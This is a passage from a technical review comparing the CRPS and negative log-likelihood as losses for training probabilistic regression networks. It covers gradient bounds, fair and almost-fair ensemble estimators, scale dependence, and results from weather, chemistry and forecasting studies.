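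Astronomers brought the method to neural networks. *Uncertain Photometric Redshifts with Deep Learning Methods* (D'Isanto, 2017) replaced the NLL with the CRPS in a mixture density network that estimated redshift, a measure of distance, from images taken through a few colour filters. *Photometric redshift estimation via deep learning* (D'Isanto and Polsterer, 2017) then compared the two losses on quasars, using only one network design and one dataset, with 100,000 training objects and 85,000 test objects. Each network scored better on the loss it was trained with. PIT histograms showed better calibration for the CRPS-trained network, which was well calibrated after 500 epochs, while the likelihood-trained network had begun to deteriorate by 10,000.

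In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) brought CRPS training back to weather forecasting. Their network took summaries of 50 simulations for a German weather station and output the mean and standard deviation of the temperature 48 hours ahead. On forecasts for 2016, the raw simulations had an average CRPS of 1.16, the best conventional correction 0.80 and the best network 0.78. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the conventional method used maximum likelihood and also had a different structure from the network.

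Rasp and Lerch knew of only one earlier network trained this way. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites an older related method, the DISCO Nets of Bouchacourt and colleagues (2016). These networks estimated hand poses by sampling, and a special case of their loss is the energy score, the multidimensional version of the CRPS.

### Gradients with a ceiling

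Call the bracket in the Gaussian formula g(z), so that the CRPS is σg(z). Because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), the terms containing φ cancel when g is differentiated, which leaves g′(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1. The chain rule then gives

∂CRPS/∂μ = 1 − 2Φ(z)

∂CRPS/∂σ = g(z) − z g′(z) = 2φ(z) − 1/√π.

The corresponding gradients of the NLL are −z/σ and (1 − z²)/σ. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) emphasise in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* that the CRPS gradients are bounded. The gradient for the mean lies between −1 and 1, and the gradient for the standard deviation between −0.56 and 0.23. The table shows both losses at σ = 1. A negative gradient for σ means a training step widens the distribution.

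| Residual y − μ | NLL, gradient for μ | CRPS, gradient for μ | NLL, gradient for σ | CRPS, gradient for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.38 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.68 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.95 | −3 | −0.46 |
| 5 | −5 | −1.00 | −24 | −0.56 |

Under the NLL, one reading five standard deviations from the predicted mean pushes σ up as hard as 24 perfect predictions push it down. Under the CRPS, two or three perfect predictions are enough to balance that reading. Training with the CRPS is therefore less sensitive to faulty measurements and genuine extremes alike.

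The gradient for the mean also depends only on where the observation falls within the predicted distribution, because Φ(z) is the observation's PIT value. An error of one predicted standard deviation gives a gradient of size 0.68 whether σ is 0.01 or 0.28, the two values in the sine-curve example. The corresponding NLL gradients, as shown earlier, have sizes 100 and 3.5. For small errors, the CRPS gradient is approximately −0.80(y − μ)/σ. Apart from the constant, this is the gradient of the β-NLL at β = 0.5, the setting that gives well-fitted and badly fitted regions about equal influence. Training a Gaussian network with the CRPS therefore balances these regions in a similar way, without a stop-gradient.

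These bounds apply to the network's outputs. Brunzema and colleagues stress that they do not limit the gradients further back, and that a model which feeds its predictions back in as inputs multiplies those gradients at every step. In their experiments with such models, training with the CRPS still remained finite, whereas the NLL could produce gradients orders of magnitude larger.

If the network outputs log σ instead of σ, the gradient for that output is multiplied by σ, so it has no fixed upper limit. Learning rates tuned for the NLL may also need retuning, because the CRPS gradients can differ in size. For a predicted mean of 150, a standard deviation of 1 and a reading of 153, the NLL gradients were −3 for the mean and −4 for the log-variance, while the CRPS gradients are −1.00 and −0.28.

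### The best width for a single error

For one observation with a fixed mean, the CRPS gradient with respect to σ is zero when 2φ(z) = 1/√π, which means z² = log 2. *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models* (Camporeale and Carè, 2020) gives the optimal variance for an error e as e²/log 2, compared with e² under the NLL. The optimal standard deviation is therefore about 1.20|e| under the CRPS and |e| under the NLL.

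The two losses still agree on the right width when there are many Gaussian observations. Under the CRPS, at the correct σ, the roughly 40% of observations more than 0.83σ from the mean push the distribution wider, and the other 60% push it narrower. Under the NLL, only 32% push it wider, but some of them push very strongly.

The CRPS cannot fall below zero, so memorising a training point cannot lower the loss without limit, as it can with the NLL. If the predicted mean equals a training target, the loss is 0.23σ, and shrinking σ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by only about 0.002. But the gradient with respect to σ stays at 0.23 and still pushes σ towards zero, so a network that fits its training noise will still learn variances that are too small.

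Camporeale and Carè point out that if a model can choose a separate σ for each observation, both losses are lowest when σ is proportional to the size of that observation's error. The standardised residuals then all have the same magnitude instead of following a normal distribution. To counter this, they keep the mean prediction fixed and add a penalty on the difference between the distribution of the standardised residuals and a standard normal. They also note that the CRPS treats overconfidence and underconfidence more symmetrically than the NLL does.

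### Quantile outputs

A network can output quantiles, such as the 5%, 10%, ..., 95% quantiles, without assuming a Gaussian or any other formula for the distribution. It then minimises twice their average pinball loss, which approximates the CRPS if there are enough levels. With these 19 levels, the network isn't trained directly on anything beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles, so a user who needs the 99% quantile has to add it or extrapolate.

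Independent outputs can also come out in the wrong order, for example with the predicted 60% quantile below the 50% one. Sorting them fixes this and always lowers the loss, because swapping two out-of-order values reduces the summed pinball loss by the difference between their quantile levels times the distance between the values.

Oreshkin, Tavker and Efimov (2025), in *Probabilistic Pretraining for Neural Regression*, avoid choosing levels in advance by making the level q an input. For each training example, they draw q uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute one pinball loss:

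```
for each batch (x, y):
    q    = uniform random number in (0, 1) for each example
    yhat = network(x, q)
    loss = average of (y - yhat) * (q - indicator(y <= yhat))
    take one gradient step on loss
```

Averaged over q, this loss is half the CRPS. The network therefore learns the whole quantile function and can return any quantile. Feeding it random values of q produces random draws from the predictive distribution. One part of the network processes the input once and a smaller part runs for each quantile level, so extra quantiles take little computation.

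### Sampled outputs

The distance form needs only draws from the model, so it works for networks whose distribution has no formula at all. Such a network receives random noise along with the input, and each new noise value gives a different prediction, or ensemble member. For M members x₁, …, x_M, the plain estimate of the CRPS is

(1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

This is the exact CRPS of a distribution that puts probability 1/M on each member, but it is a biased estimate of the CRPS of the distribution the members were drawn from. Of the M² terms in the double sum, M compare a member with itself and are zero, which shrinks the average distance by a factor of (M − 1)/M. With two members, the reward for spread is only half of what it should be.

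The effect on training can be large. Suppose the target is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network draws from a Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation s. The expected plain loss is

√(2(s² + σ²)/π) − ((M − 1)/M) · s/√π,

which is lowest at s = σr/√(2 − r²), where r = (M − 1)/M.

| Members per input in training | Best s as a share of σ | Coverage of the resulting 90% intervals |
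|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 47% |
| 4 | 63% | 70% |
| 10 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% |

The fair CRPS fixes this by dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², so that the average covers only pairs of different members. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) describes fair scores as those that reward ensembles whose members behave as if they and the observation came from the same distribution. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the Python library scoringrules, makes the plain version the default for evaluation, because people who act on a forecast usually have only the available members. The fair version suits training better, because the aim is to get the underlying distribution right and the user can draw more members later.

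### The stray member

The fair CRPS also has a weakness, because it can be zero even when one ensemble member is far from the observation. Suppose every member but the last equals the observation, and the last is at distance d. The first term is d/M. The double sum counts the distance d twice for each of the other M − 1 members, so the second term is 2(M − 1)d/(2M(M − 1)) = d/M. The two terms cancel, so the loss is zero for any d.

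*DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which describes a model of the upper ocean and sea ice, shows that the problem is broader with two members. Any pair on opposite sides of the observation has a loss of zero. If the observation is 150 cm, predictions of 149 and 151 have the same loss as predictions of 50 and 250. If both members are on the same side, the loss equals the distance from the observation to the nearer one. Predictions of 153 and 190 give a loss of 3 cm, and the member at 190 receives no gradient.

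The expected loss is still correct. A network that draws its members independently from a very wide distribution will often put both on the same side of the reading, which raises its loss. But individual gradients can be uninformative. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) add in *AIFS-CRPS* that networks often train with low-precision numbers, which makes the degenerate cases more likely.

Their compromise is the almost-fair CRPS, a weighted average of α parts fair and 1 − α parts plain. It equals

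(1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − ((1 − ε)/(2M(M − 1))) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|, with ε = (1 − α)/M.

They set α = 0.95, which a follow-up, *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), kept. With two members, ε is 0.025, so a stray member at distance d now adds 0.0125d to the loss, which weakly pulls it back. This also brings back a little of the old bias. In the Gaussian calculation above, the best spread with two members becomes 95% of the true spread, and 90% intervals cover about 88%. With four members, the best spread is 98% of the true one.

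Lang and colleagues also rearrange the loss into a sum over pairs of |xⱼ − y| + |xₖ − y| − (1 − ε)|xⱼ − xₖ|. The triangle inequality guarantees that no term is negative, so the computer never subtracts two large, nearly equal totals. Choi and Hong (2026) write in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* that the fair and almost-fair versions are now the usual losses for weather models that generate each forecast step in a single network evaluation.

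Both versions assume that the members do not influence one another. A network that computes two members jointly could place one far below and one far above any plausible reading, and the fair CRPS would always be zero. Some methods for correcting weather ensembles let members interact, for example by adjusting each one according to the ensemble average. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) shows that minimising the fair score of a small ensemble can then produce unreliable forecasts. It proposes a network that processes each member separately, and so cannot use information from the rest of the ensemble. Whether a fair loss exists for interacting members appears to be an open question.

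### A network trained to produce samples

Kelen and colleagues built a general-purpose regression network trained with the fair estimator. One part of the network processes the input. A second, smaller part takes the result, with random numbers from a standard normal distribution appended, and outputs one sample of the target. Only the second part has to run again for each new sample.

Comparing all pairs of samples is slow, since 1,000 samples form 499,500 pairs. Kelen and colleagues derived an equivalent formula that only needs the samples in sorted order, ŷ₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ ŷ₍ₙ₎:

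(2/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ (ŷ₍ᵢ₎ − y) · ((n − 1) · 1{y < ŷ₍ᵢ₎} − i + 1).

For predictions of 153 and 190 and a reading of 150, the first term of the sum is 3 × 1 and the second is 40 × 0, so the sum is 3 cm, as before.

A network that only outputs equally likely samples rarely samples improbable values during training, and it tends to smooth over fine detail. One variant also outputs a weight for each sample, so it can sample a rare region often and give those samples low weights. Another variant has several output heads that each cover part of the distribution. Kelen and colleagues compared these versions by training them on the Mona Lisa, with a pixel's row as the input and its column as the target, and with pixels sampled in proportion to brightness. The versions with a single head missed the details, while a version with several overlapping sets of heads reproduced the picture accurately.

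On the UCI datasets, the simpler weighted network did best overall. The table compares an ensemble of these weighted networks with a deep ensemble of Gaussian networks and with mixture density networks that also model epistemic uncertainty. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | NLL, Gaussian ensemble | NLL, mixture networks | NLL, CRPS samples | RMSE, Gaussian ensemble | RMSE, mixture networks | RMSE, CRPS samples |
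|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.44 | 2.36 | 2.32 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.91 |
| Concrete | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.95 | 5.19 | 5.25 | 4.94 |
| Energy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Power plant | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 3.73 | 3.86 | 3.62 |
| Protein | 2.66 | 1.96 | 2.05 | 4.20 | 4.09 | 3.47 |
| Yacht | −0.02 | 0.63 | −0.16 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The network trained on samples had the lowest RMSE on five of these six datasets and was within 0.01 of the best on the sixth. Kelen and colleagues attribute this to the absolute-error term in the CRPS, which directly trains the location of the prediction. The NLL results are harder to interpret because samples don't provide a density, so the scores depend on a separate density estimate.

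The wine dataset shows a difference between the losses themselves. Its target takes only six values, and the mixture networks placed a very narrow Gaussian on each one. This gave them an NLL of −5.11, against 0.80 for the samples. Kelen and colleagues note that a model could drive the NLL towards minus infinity this way while giving all six values equal probability, which would make its predictions useless.

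They checked calibration by counting how many observations fell below each predicted percentile. Calibration was close to ideal on most datasets but poor on yacht and naval propulsion. The same errors appeared on the training data, so they suspect the training procedure, perhaps too high a learning rate. The whole benchmark took about 1.5 hours for a plain mixture density network, 2.1 times as long for the weighted sampling network and 7 times as long for an ensemble of them.

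The benchmark does not separate the effect of the CRPS from that of the flexible output, because the Gaussian ensemble differs in both its loss and its output distribution. The mixture networks are a closer comparison, but they handle epistemic uncertainty differently. Kelen and colleagues also chose the weighted network as the best of several variants on these same datasets, which slightly favours it.

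## Which distribution does each loss favour when the model cannot be exactly right?

The NLL and the CRPS are both strictly proper, so a network that can represent the true distribution and has unlimited data learns that distribution with either loss. The two losses give different results when the network's family of distributions is wrong, when data are few, or when the noise level changes after training. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the difference caused by a wrong family would remain even with infinite data.

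### What a wrong width costs

Suppose the target follows a standard normal distribution, and a model predicts a normal distribution with the right mean but standard deviation s. The excess loss is the expected loss of this forecast minus that of the true distribution.

For the NLL, the average squared target is 1, so the expected loss is ½ log(2πs²) + 1/(2s²). Subtracting its value at s = 1 gives an excess of

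log s + 1/(2s²) − ½.

For the CRPS, the distance form E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| is convenient. X − Y is normal with variance 1 + s², X − X′ is normal with variance 2s², and a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation τ has an average absolute value of τ√(2/π). The excess is therefore

(√(2(1 + s²)) − s − 1) / √π.

| Error in the standard deviation | NLL, too wide | NLL, too narrow | CRPS, too wide | CRPS, too narrow |
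|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0097 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Factor 1.5 | 0.128 | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Factor 2 | 0.318 | 0.807 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Factor 4 | 0.918 | 6.114 | 0.469 | 0.117 |

If one forecast's spread is too large by some factor and another's is too small by the same factor, the wide forecast has the lower NLL and the narrow one has the lower CRPS. The difference is negligible when the spread is off by 10% and large when it is off by a factor of two or more.

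As s shrinks to zero, the NLL goes to infinity, but the excess CRPS rises only to 0.234, so a forecast with no spread has the same CRPS as one that is 2.83 times too wide. As s grows, the NLL rises only logarithmically, while the CRPS rises in proportion to s.

The CRPS favours narrow forecasts when the standard deviations being compared are wrong by the same factor, but not when they are wrong by the same amount. If the true standard deviation is 1, forecasting 0.5 raises the expected CRPS by 0.046, while forecasting 1.5 raises it by 0.028.

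### Does this hold beyond the Gaussian?

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it does for the CRPS in every scale family, meaning any set of distributions made by stretching and shrinking a single one.

The excess CRPS is ∫(F − G)² dx, where F and G are the predicted and true cumulative distributions. Swapping F and G leaves it unchanged, and stretching both by a factor c multiplies it by c. If a forecast is c times too wide, swapping it with the target gives a forecast that is c times too narrow, with the same excess CRPS. Shrinking both by c then returns the target to its original width and divides the excess CRPS by c. A forecast that is c times too wide therefore has exactly c times the excess CRPS of one that is c times too narrow, as the table shows.

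The argument fails for the NLL because its excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when F and G are swapped and stays the same when both are rescaled. Buchweitz and colleagues instead check standard distributions one by one. The NLL penalises overestimating the scale less than underestimating it for the normal, Laplace, exponential, Weibull and gamma distributions, and more for the inverse gamma. It penalises the two errors equally for the Cauchy.

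The asymmetry can also reverse for other parameters. For a Poisson distribution, which a network might use to predict counts, the likelihood loss penalises underestimating the rate less than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true rate is 10, predicting 5 raises the expected loss by 1.93 nats and predicting 20 raises it by 3.07 nats.

On average, the CRPS penalises a forecast shifted up as much as one shifted down by the same amount, whatever the shape of the distribution. The NLL does so only when the distribution is symmetric. On forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, which are skewed to the right, Buchweitz and colleagues found that the average NLL was lower for forecasts shifted down than for those shifted up. A plausible reason is that the long upper tail of a lowered forecast still covers most outcomes, whereas common outcomes fall below the steep lower edge of a raised one.

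### Rankings of real forecasts

These asymmetries are large enough to change how real forecasters rank. Buchweitz and colleagues took ten leading teams from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of weekly deaths in each US state from April 2020 to March 2023. They ranked the teams by NLL and by CRPS on each task and averaged the ranks. The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the NLL than under the CRPS, and none of them ranked lower. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked 1.75 places higher on average under the CRPS, and again none ranked lower. An ensemble of the other teams' forecasts came first under both losses, but another team was sixth under the NLL and second under the CRPS.

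The 50 published entries of the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which teams predicted nine quantiles of retail sales, showed the same pattern. For both datasets, Buchweitz and colleagues had to convert quantiles into densities to compute the NLL, so the NLL ranks depend partly on how the conversion fills in the tails.

Their third test, which does not use rankings, compared the maximum summer temperatures of 30 climate models with observations at about 3,000 places, after correcting each model's mean. At places where a model's distribution was too wide by some factor, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the excess CRPS fell for all 30 models. At places where it was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the excess NLL fell for all 30. The simulated and observed distributions had different shapes, so the effect does not depend on the theorems' exact assumptions.

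### One Gaussian and a few outliers

During training, a network can choose any member of its distribution family. The likelihood and CRPS losses are minimised by different members only when the family does not contain the true distribution. If it does, both losses are lowest at the true width, so the asymmetry alone does not cause the difference.

Suppose 95% of the observations come from a standard normal distribution and 5% from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The model is a single normal distribution with mean 0, and only its standard deviation s is free.

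The NLL is lowest when s² equals the average squared observation, which is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the learned standard deviation is 2.44.

The expected CRPS is

0.95 √(2(s² + 1)/π) + 0.05 √(2(s² + 100)/π) − s/√π.

Setting its derivative to zero gives

√2 · s · [0.95/√(s² + 1) + 0.05/√(s² + 100)] = 1,

which holds at s = 1.10. The outliers raise the standard deviation by 144% under the NLL and by 10% under the CRPS.

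| Nominal interval | Correct half-width | NLL fit, half-width | NLL fit, coverage | CRPS fit, half-width | CRPS fit, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.65 | 86% | 0.74 | 52% |
| 90% | 1.88 | 4.01 | 96.6% | 1.80 | 88.9% |
| 99% | 12.8 | 6.28 | 97.4% | 2.82 | 95.7% |

The CRPS fit is clearly better for a user who cares about the bulk of the data. Its 50% and 90% intervals are nearly right, while those of the NLL fit are more than twice as wide as they should be. CRPS is the natural choice when the outliers are faulty measurements.

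A user who cares about the tails should slightly prefer the NLL fit. Its 99% intervals miss 2.6% of observations, compared with 4.3% for the CRPS fit and the nominal 1%. Both sets of intervals are far too short, because no Gaussian can be narrow in the middle and still extend to 12.8. The better remedy is a family with heavier tails or a mixture of two Gaussians. The mixture could fit these data exactly, which would remove the disagreement between the losses.

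Comparing the two fits on a test set would not show which is better either, because the NLL fit has the lower expected NLL (2.31 against 3.49) and the CRPS fit has the lower expected CRPS (0.91 against 1.03).

The example also explains why the likelihood fit in the 2005 weather study by Gneiting and colleagues had intervals that were too wide. They attribute this to the NLL's sensitivity to extreme errors. For a Gaussian, the NLL grows with the square of the standardised error, while the CRPS grows only linearly. This difference depends on the distribution as well as the loss. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that both losses grow linearly for a Laplace distribution. They call a score robust only if it stays bounded however far away the observation is, so neither loss is robust by their definition. Their robust version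 of the CRPS caps distances at a chosen limit c.

The CRPS can also favour a wider distribution than the NLL does. For the table that is equally likely to be 120 cm or 180 cm long, the best Gaussian has a standard deviation of 36 cm under the CRPS and 30 cm under the NLL. The observations here lie away from the middle and have almost no tails, whereas in the outlier example, where the CRPS favoured the narrower distribution, most observations were near the middle and a few were far out.

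Several recent works, including *ScoringBench* (2026), advise choosing the score by the part of the distribution that matters in use. *ScoringBench*, a benchmark of models for tabular data, reports a set of proper scores because it serves no single application. For users who care about the tails, a threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared gap at each threshold x by a weight w(x), which can be larger for extreme values. This score remains proper. Simply giving extreme observations more weight in the NLL makes it improper, and the weighted versions that stay proper are less intuitive. However, Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weight function makes the CRPS symmetric for errors of both location and scale.

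### When the noise level changes

Buchweitz and colleagues also consider a forecaster who knows the training distribution perfectly and expects the noise level to shift, but doesn't know in which direction. Suppose the standard deviation was 1 in training and is equally likely to be 2 or ½ in use. Predicting a standard deviation of 1 seems the honest choice.

Both losses favour a wider forecast when the forecast is fixed and the true noise varies. With a forecast standard deviation of 1, the excess NLL is 0.807 and the excess CRPS is 0.092 if the noise standard deviation doubles, compared with 0.318 and 0.046 if it halves. Doubling adds more loss in both cases, and a wider forecast reduces that loss.

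The best Gaussian under the NLL has a variance equal to the average of the two possible variances, (4 + ¼)/2 = 2.125, which gives a standard deviation of 1.46. Under the CRPS, the best standard deviation is 1.15. The same difference arises without any shift when the network's inputs do not identify which of two noise levels applies.

For the CRPS, the direction of this hedge generally depends on the family of distributions. Buchweitz and colleagues show that the hedge also widens the forecast for the exponential distribution.

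### When data are few

If the assumed distribution family is correct, the NLL makes better use of a limited sample than the CRPS. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) drew 1,000 samples of 500 observations from a normal distribution and fitted the mean and standard deviation with each loss. The estimates of the standard deviation varied slightly less with the NLL.

Under standard large-sample theory, the standard deviation estimated from n Gaussian observations has variance 0.50σ²/n with the NLL and 0.62σ²/n with the CRPS. The CRPS therefore needs about 24% more data to estimate the standard deviation as precisely, but only about 5% more for the mean.

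CRPS estimation can lose more efficiency in other models. *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) studied distributions for extremes that occur at several places at once, such as record rainfall. In the simple case where a likelihood was available for comparison, the CRPS estimates were about half as efficient as the likelihood estimates.

These figures assume the correct distribution family, the case where maximum likelihood performs best. With 5% outliers, the NLL estimate of the width converges to 2.44, which is wrong, so its precision is of little use. The figures also describe models with a few parameters. If a large network fits the noise in its training data, that is a more serious problem than statistical inefficiency, and it occurs under both losses.

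### Which observations dominate the average?

Changing the units rescales the CRPS but adds a constant to the NLL. Neither effect changes which model is best for one dataset with constant noise, but the difference matters when the noise varies between observations, because the loss averages over all of them.

In the earlier example, half the tables are short, with 1 cm of noise, and half are long, with 3 cm. Two models each predict the right width for one kind of table and half the right width for the other. Model A predicts 1.5 cm for long tables, and Model B predicts 0.5 cm for short ones.

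| | Excess NLL | Excess CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, too narrow on long tables | 0.40 | 0.069 cm |
| Model B, too narrow on short tables | 0.40 | 0.023 cm |

The two models have the same NLL, but the CRPS penalises the same relative error three times as much where the noise is three times larger.

Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if small errors in location and scale, proportional to the true distribution's standard deviation, raise the expected score by an amount that does not depend on that standard deviation. The NLL has this property. For a Gaussian, misjudging σ by a small fraction t raises the expected score by about t² under the NLL and about 0.14σt² under the CRPS. The absolute error also scales with σ, and the squared error scales with σ².

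They do not ask for a score that gives the same value at every scale, because such a score would have to ignore sharpness.

In one of their examples, a regression model predicted the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out the 20 or so segments with the highest predicted counts halved the average CRPS. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) reports the same tendency in simulations of perfect forecasts, where the average CRPS rose much faster with the noise level than the average NLL did.

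Scale dependence also makes the CRPS less reliable for selecting the right model from limited data. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, and compared the true model with versions whose noise was slightly too large or too small. The true model had the best NLL considerably more often than it had the best CRPS.

Their alternative is the scaled CRPS. Written so that lower is better, it is

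E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Like the Gaussian NLL, it divides the error by the predicted spread and adds the logarithm of the spread. Like the CRPS, it grows linearly with the error for a Gaussian and needs only samples. It is strictly proper and locally scale invariant. In the simulated series, it chose the true model about as often as the NLL.

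The scaled CRPS falls between the NLL and the CRPS on the earlier examples. When the truth is standard normal, doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises the expected loss by 0.137 and halving it raises the loss by 0.235, so the scaled CRPS favours wide forecasts, but less strongly than the NLL. With 5% outliers, it gives a standard deviation of 1.46, and the nominal 90% intervals cover 94%.

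The scaled CRPS requires a positive spread, so it cannot score a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all have the same value. Bolin and Wallin left open how local scale invariance affects parameter estimation, which includes training a network.

Weighting noisy cases more heavily isn't always a fault. Bolin and Wallin's own counterexample is a model of disease cases in counties of different sizes, where weighting counties equally would give people in small counties more influence. In a network, the extra weight also makes training less likely to neglect badly fitted regions, as NLL training did on the sine curve.

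Standardising the targets removes differences in units, for instance between temperature and pressure. It leaves differences in noise within one target untouched.

### Density at a point, or distance?

The NLL is a local loss, meaning that it depends only on the density the forecast gives to the observed value. Apart from rescaling and added constants, it is the only proper local loss when there are more than two possible outcomes. The CRPS also depends on where the forecast puts the rest of its probability.

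Bosse and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. Both give a probability of 0.35 to the actual result, two goals, but one spreads the rest of its probability much further away. For example, suppose forecast A gives 0.325 each to one and three goals, and forecast B gives 0.325 each to zero and four. The NLL is −log 0.35 = 1.05 for both. The CRPS, computed with a sum over whole numbers instead of an integral, is 0.21 for A and 0.42 for B.

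Forecast A was more useful for a bookmaker, or anyone else whose losses grow with the size of the error. The argument for locality is that a forecast should be scored only on the probability it gave to what happened. Bosse and colleagues suggest that locality may be better suited to inference about a model than to decisions.

The NLL depends only on the forecast density at the observed value, and it is infinite if that density is zero. Defenders see this as an incentive to consider every possibility, however unlikely. Critics reply that forecasters have to invent tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite penalty.

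How much locality matters depends on the output distribution. A Gaussian's density falls steadily with distance from the mean, so its NLL reflects distance. With binned outputs or mixtures, the density at one value can differ greatly from the density nearby, and the NLL does not reward a forecast for putting probability near the outcome. Smoothing the target over neighbouring bins makes the loss depend on distance, as does using the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes among its measures. This score evaluates the forecast at every threshold, as the CRPS does, but its penalty is logarithmic instead of squared, so it is more severe on outcomes to which the forecast gave almost no probability.

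## Do networks trained with CRPS do better than networks trained with likelihood?

In most recent comparisons, networks trained with CRPS do better than networks trained with likelihood, both on accuracy and on the CRPS itself. The gains are largest where likelihood training fails, for instance because a few errors are very large or because the model uses its own predictions as inputs. When training is stable and the predicted distribution can take almost any shape, likelihood training can do better, even on the CRPS.

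One would expect each network to do better than the other on the score it was trained with, as D'Isanto and Polsterer found for quasars in 2017. The most informative experiments are therefore those in which a network does worse on the score it was trained with. If the two networks have the same architecture, then either that network's training stopped short of the best fit or the fit did not carry over to new data.

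### Energies of crystals and molecules

Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, found such a case. Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms. The last layer has 64 outputs, each a separate prediction of the energy, and the mean and standard deviation of the 64 values define a Gaussian. They trained these networks with the NLL and with the CRPS on two datasets, one of structures of barium titanate, a crystal, and one of 20,000 small molecules from the QM9 collection. The MSE rows in the table are for an ensemble of five or ten separately trained networks whose spread was rescaled on held-out data.

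| Dataset and loss | MAE (meV) | RMSE (meV) | Test NLL | Relative log-likelihood | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barium titanate, NLL | 10 | 21 | −2.34 | −34.3 | 0.29 |
| Barium titanate, CRPS | 7 | 12 | −3.41 | 36.7 | 0.05 |
| Barium titanate, MSE ensemble | 7 | 10 | −3.49 | 31.8 | 0.06 |
| QM9, NLL | 26 | 53 | −1.55 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| QM9, CRPS | 26 | 51 | −2.08 | 41.4 | 0.04 |
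| QM9, MSE ensemble | 33 | 54 | −1.63 | 13.2 | 0.09 |

The relative log-likelihood is 0 for a model that gives every prediction the same standard deviation, equal to its RMSE. It is 100 for a model whose standard deviation for each prediction equals the size of that prediction's error. The miscalibration area is 0 when the standardised errors follow a standard normal distribution.

On barium titanate, the network trained with the NLL had a worse test NLL than the one trained with the CRPS, by more than one nat per structure. Its RMSE was also 75% higher, and its uncertainties were less useful than a single constant. Kellner and Ceriotti attribute this to local minima like those on the sine curve. On QM9, the two networks were about equally accurate, and the CRPS mainly improved the uncertainties.

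The paper reports that the CRPS-trained network had better uncertainties than the MSE ensemble on every diagnostic. The table shows one exception, on barium titanate, where the ensemble had a slightly better test NLL, probably because its mean was more accurate.

Two features of the design make the advantage of the CRPS look larger or cleaner than it may be. Kellner and Ceriotti also trained networks for liquid water and for a solid electrolyte, and there they report only the NLL. Those networks were well calibrated, with miscalibration areas of 0.04 and 0.02. The comparison with the CRPS thus covers only the two datasets on which likelihood training had produced poor uncertainties. (Even on the other two, the NLL left a mark on accuracy. The MAE for water was lower than the MSE ensemble's, 218 against 231 meV, but the RMSE was higher, 413 against 369. This is what one would expect from a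 loss that excuses a few large errors.)

The other feature is the weighting of the loss. For crystals and liquids, the loss includes a term for the forces on the atoms, weighted 0.999 against 0.001 for the energy term. When the error and the standard deviation are both 10 meV, the NLL gradient is 100 per electronvolt and the CRPS gradient is 0.68. If the weights stayed the same, switching losses also changed the balance between energies and forces by a factor of more than 100, so some of the improvement on barium titanate may come from that change.

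The failure is not universal either, since *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* generally did not find it in larger networks.

### Large errors and long rollouts

Brunzema and colleagues provide the broadest test of the two losses on moving systems. Their model predicts a system's next state from its current one, then uses that prediction as the input for the following step, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. Only the last layer's weights are uncertain, and the noise is Gaussian, with one learned standard deviation per state variable. They used the same network and starting weights each time and changed only the loss.

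In an artificial example, training with the CRPS gave a more accurate noise estimate than training with the NLL. A point travels around a closed loop, slowly in some stretches and quickly in others. The measurements come at regular time intervals, so about 82% of them fall in the slow stretches, and the network makes larger errors in the fast ones. The true noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance that minimizes the NLL is the average squared error, so the errors in the fast stretches inflate the noise estimate for the whole loop, and simulated paths scatter too widely. The CRPS estimate was close to the true value.

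If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the slow stretches and 0.05 in the fast ones, the best single predicted standard deviation is roughly 0.023 under the NLL and 0.014 under the CRPS. The outliers here are places where the network is still wrong, not faulty measurements, and training with the NLL raises the predicted noise everywhere because of them.

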